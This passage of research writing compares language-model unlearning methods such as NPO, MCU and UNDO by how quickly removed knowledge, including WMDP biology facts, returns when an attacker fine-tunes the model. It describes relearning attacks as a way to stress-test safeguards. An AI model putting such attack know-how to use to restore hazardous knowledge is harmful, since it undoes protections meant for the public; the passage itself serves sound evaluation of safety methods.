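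The retrained model's relearning curve is a better standard than the slowest possible curve. If an unlearned model relearns more slowly than a retrained one, the method has added an obstacle to relearning, since a retrained model has no knowledge left to remove. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) applies this standard by unlearning 10% of the data, training the model again on a tenth of the unlearned data, and measuring how easily it completes an answer from a short opening. NPO stayed close to the retrained model throughout when the optimiser adjusted each weight matrix as a whole instead of entry by entry. That result covers one kind of relearning run, while Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and counted the most successful run.

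The WMDP tests of SAM, BECON and MCU do not include a retrained model for comparison. MCU's biology score of 25.4% on facts that the attacker didn't train on is the best evidence of removal in these tests, because it is close to guessing after up to 100 training passes. The MCU paper's formula implies that the change along minor components is also reversed if the attacker trains for long enough. However, the paper argues that the attacker's gradients along those directions differ from text to text and largely cancel out.

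There is reason to expect distillation into a fresh network to remove knowledge whatever attack is tried, because the old weights can influence the student only through the teacher's predictions. Knowledge that never affects those predictions can't reach the student. But the predictions may still reveal some of the forgotten knowledge, and unlabelled distillation text may contain the forgotten material. UNDO's student also keeps part of the old weights, so the case for UNDO depends on the relearning runs that Lee and colleagues tried.
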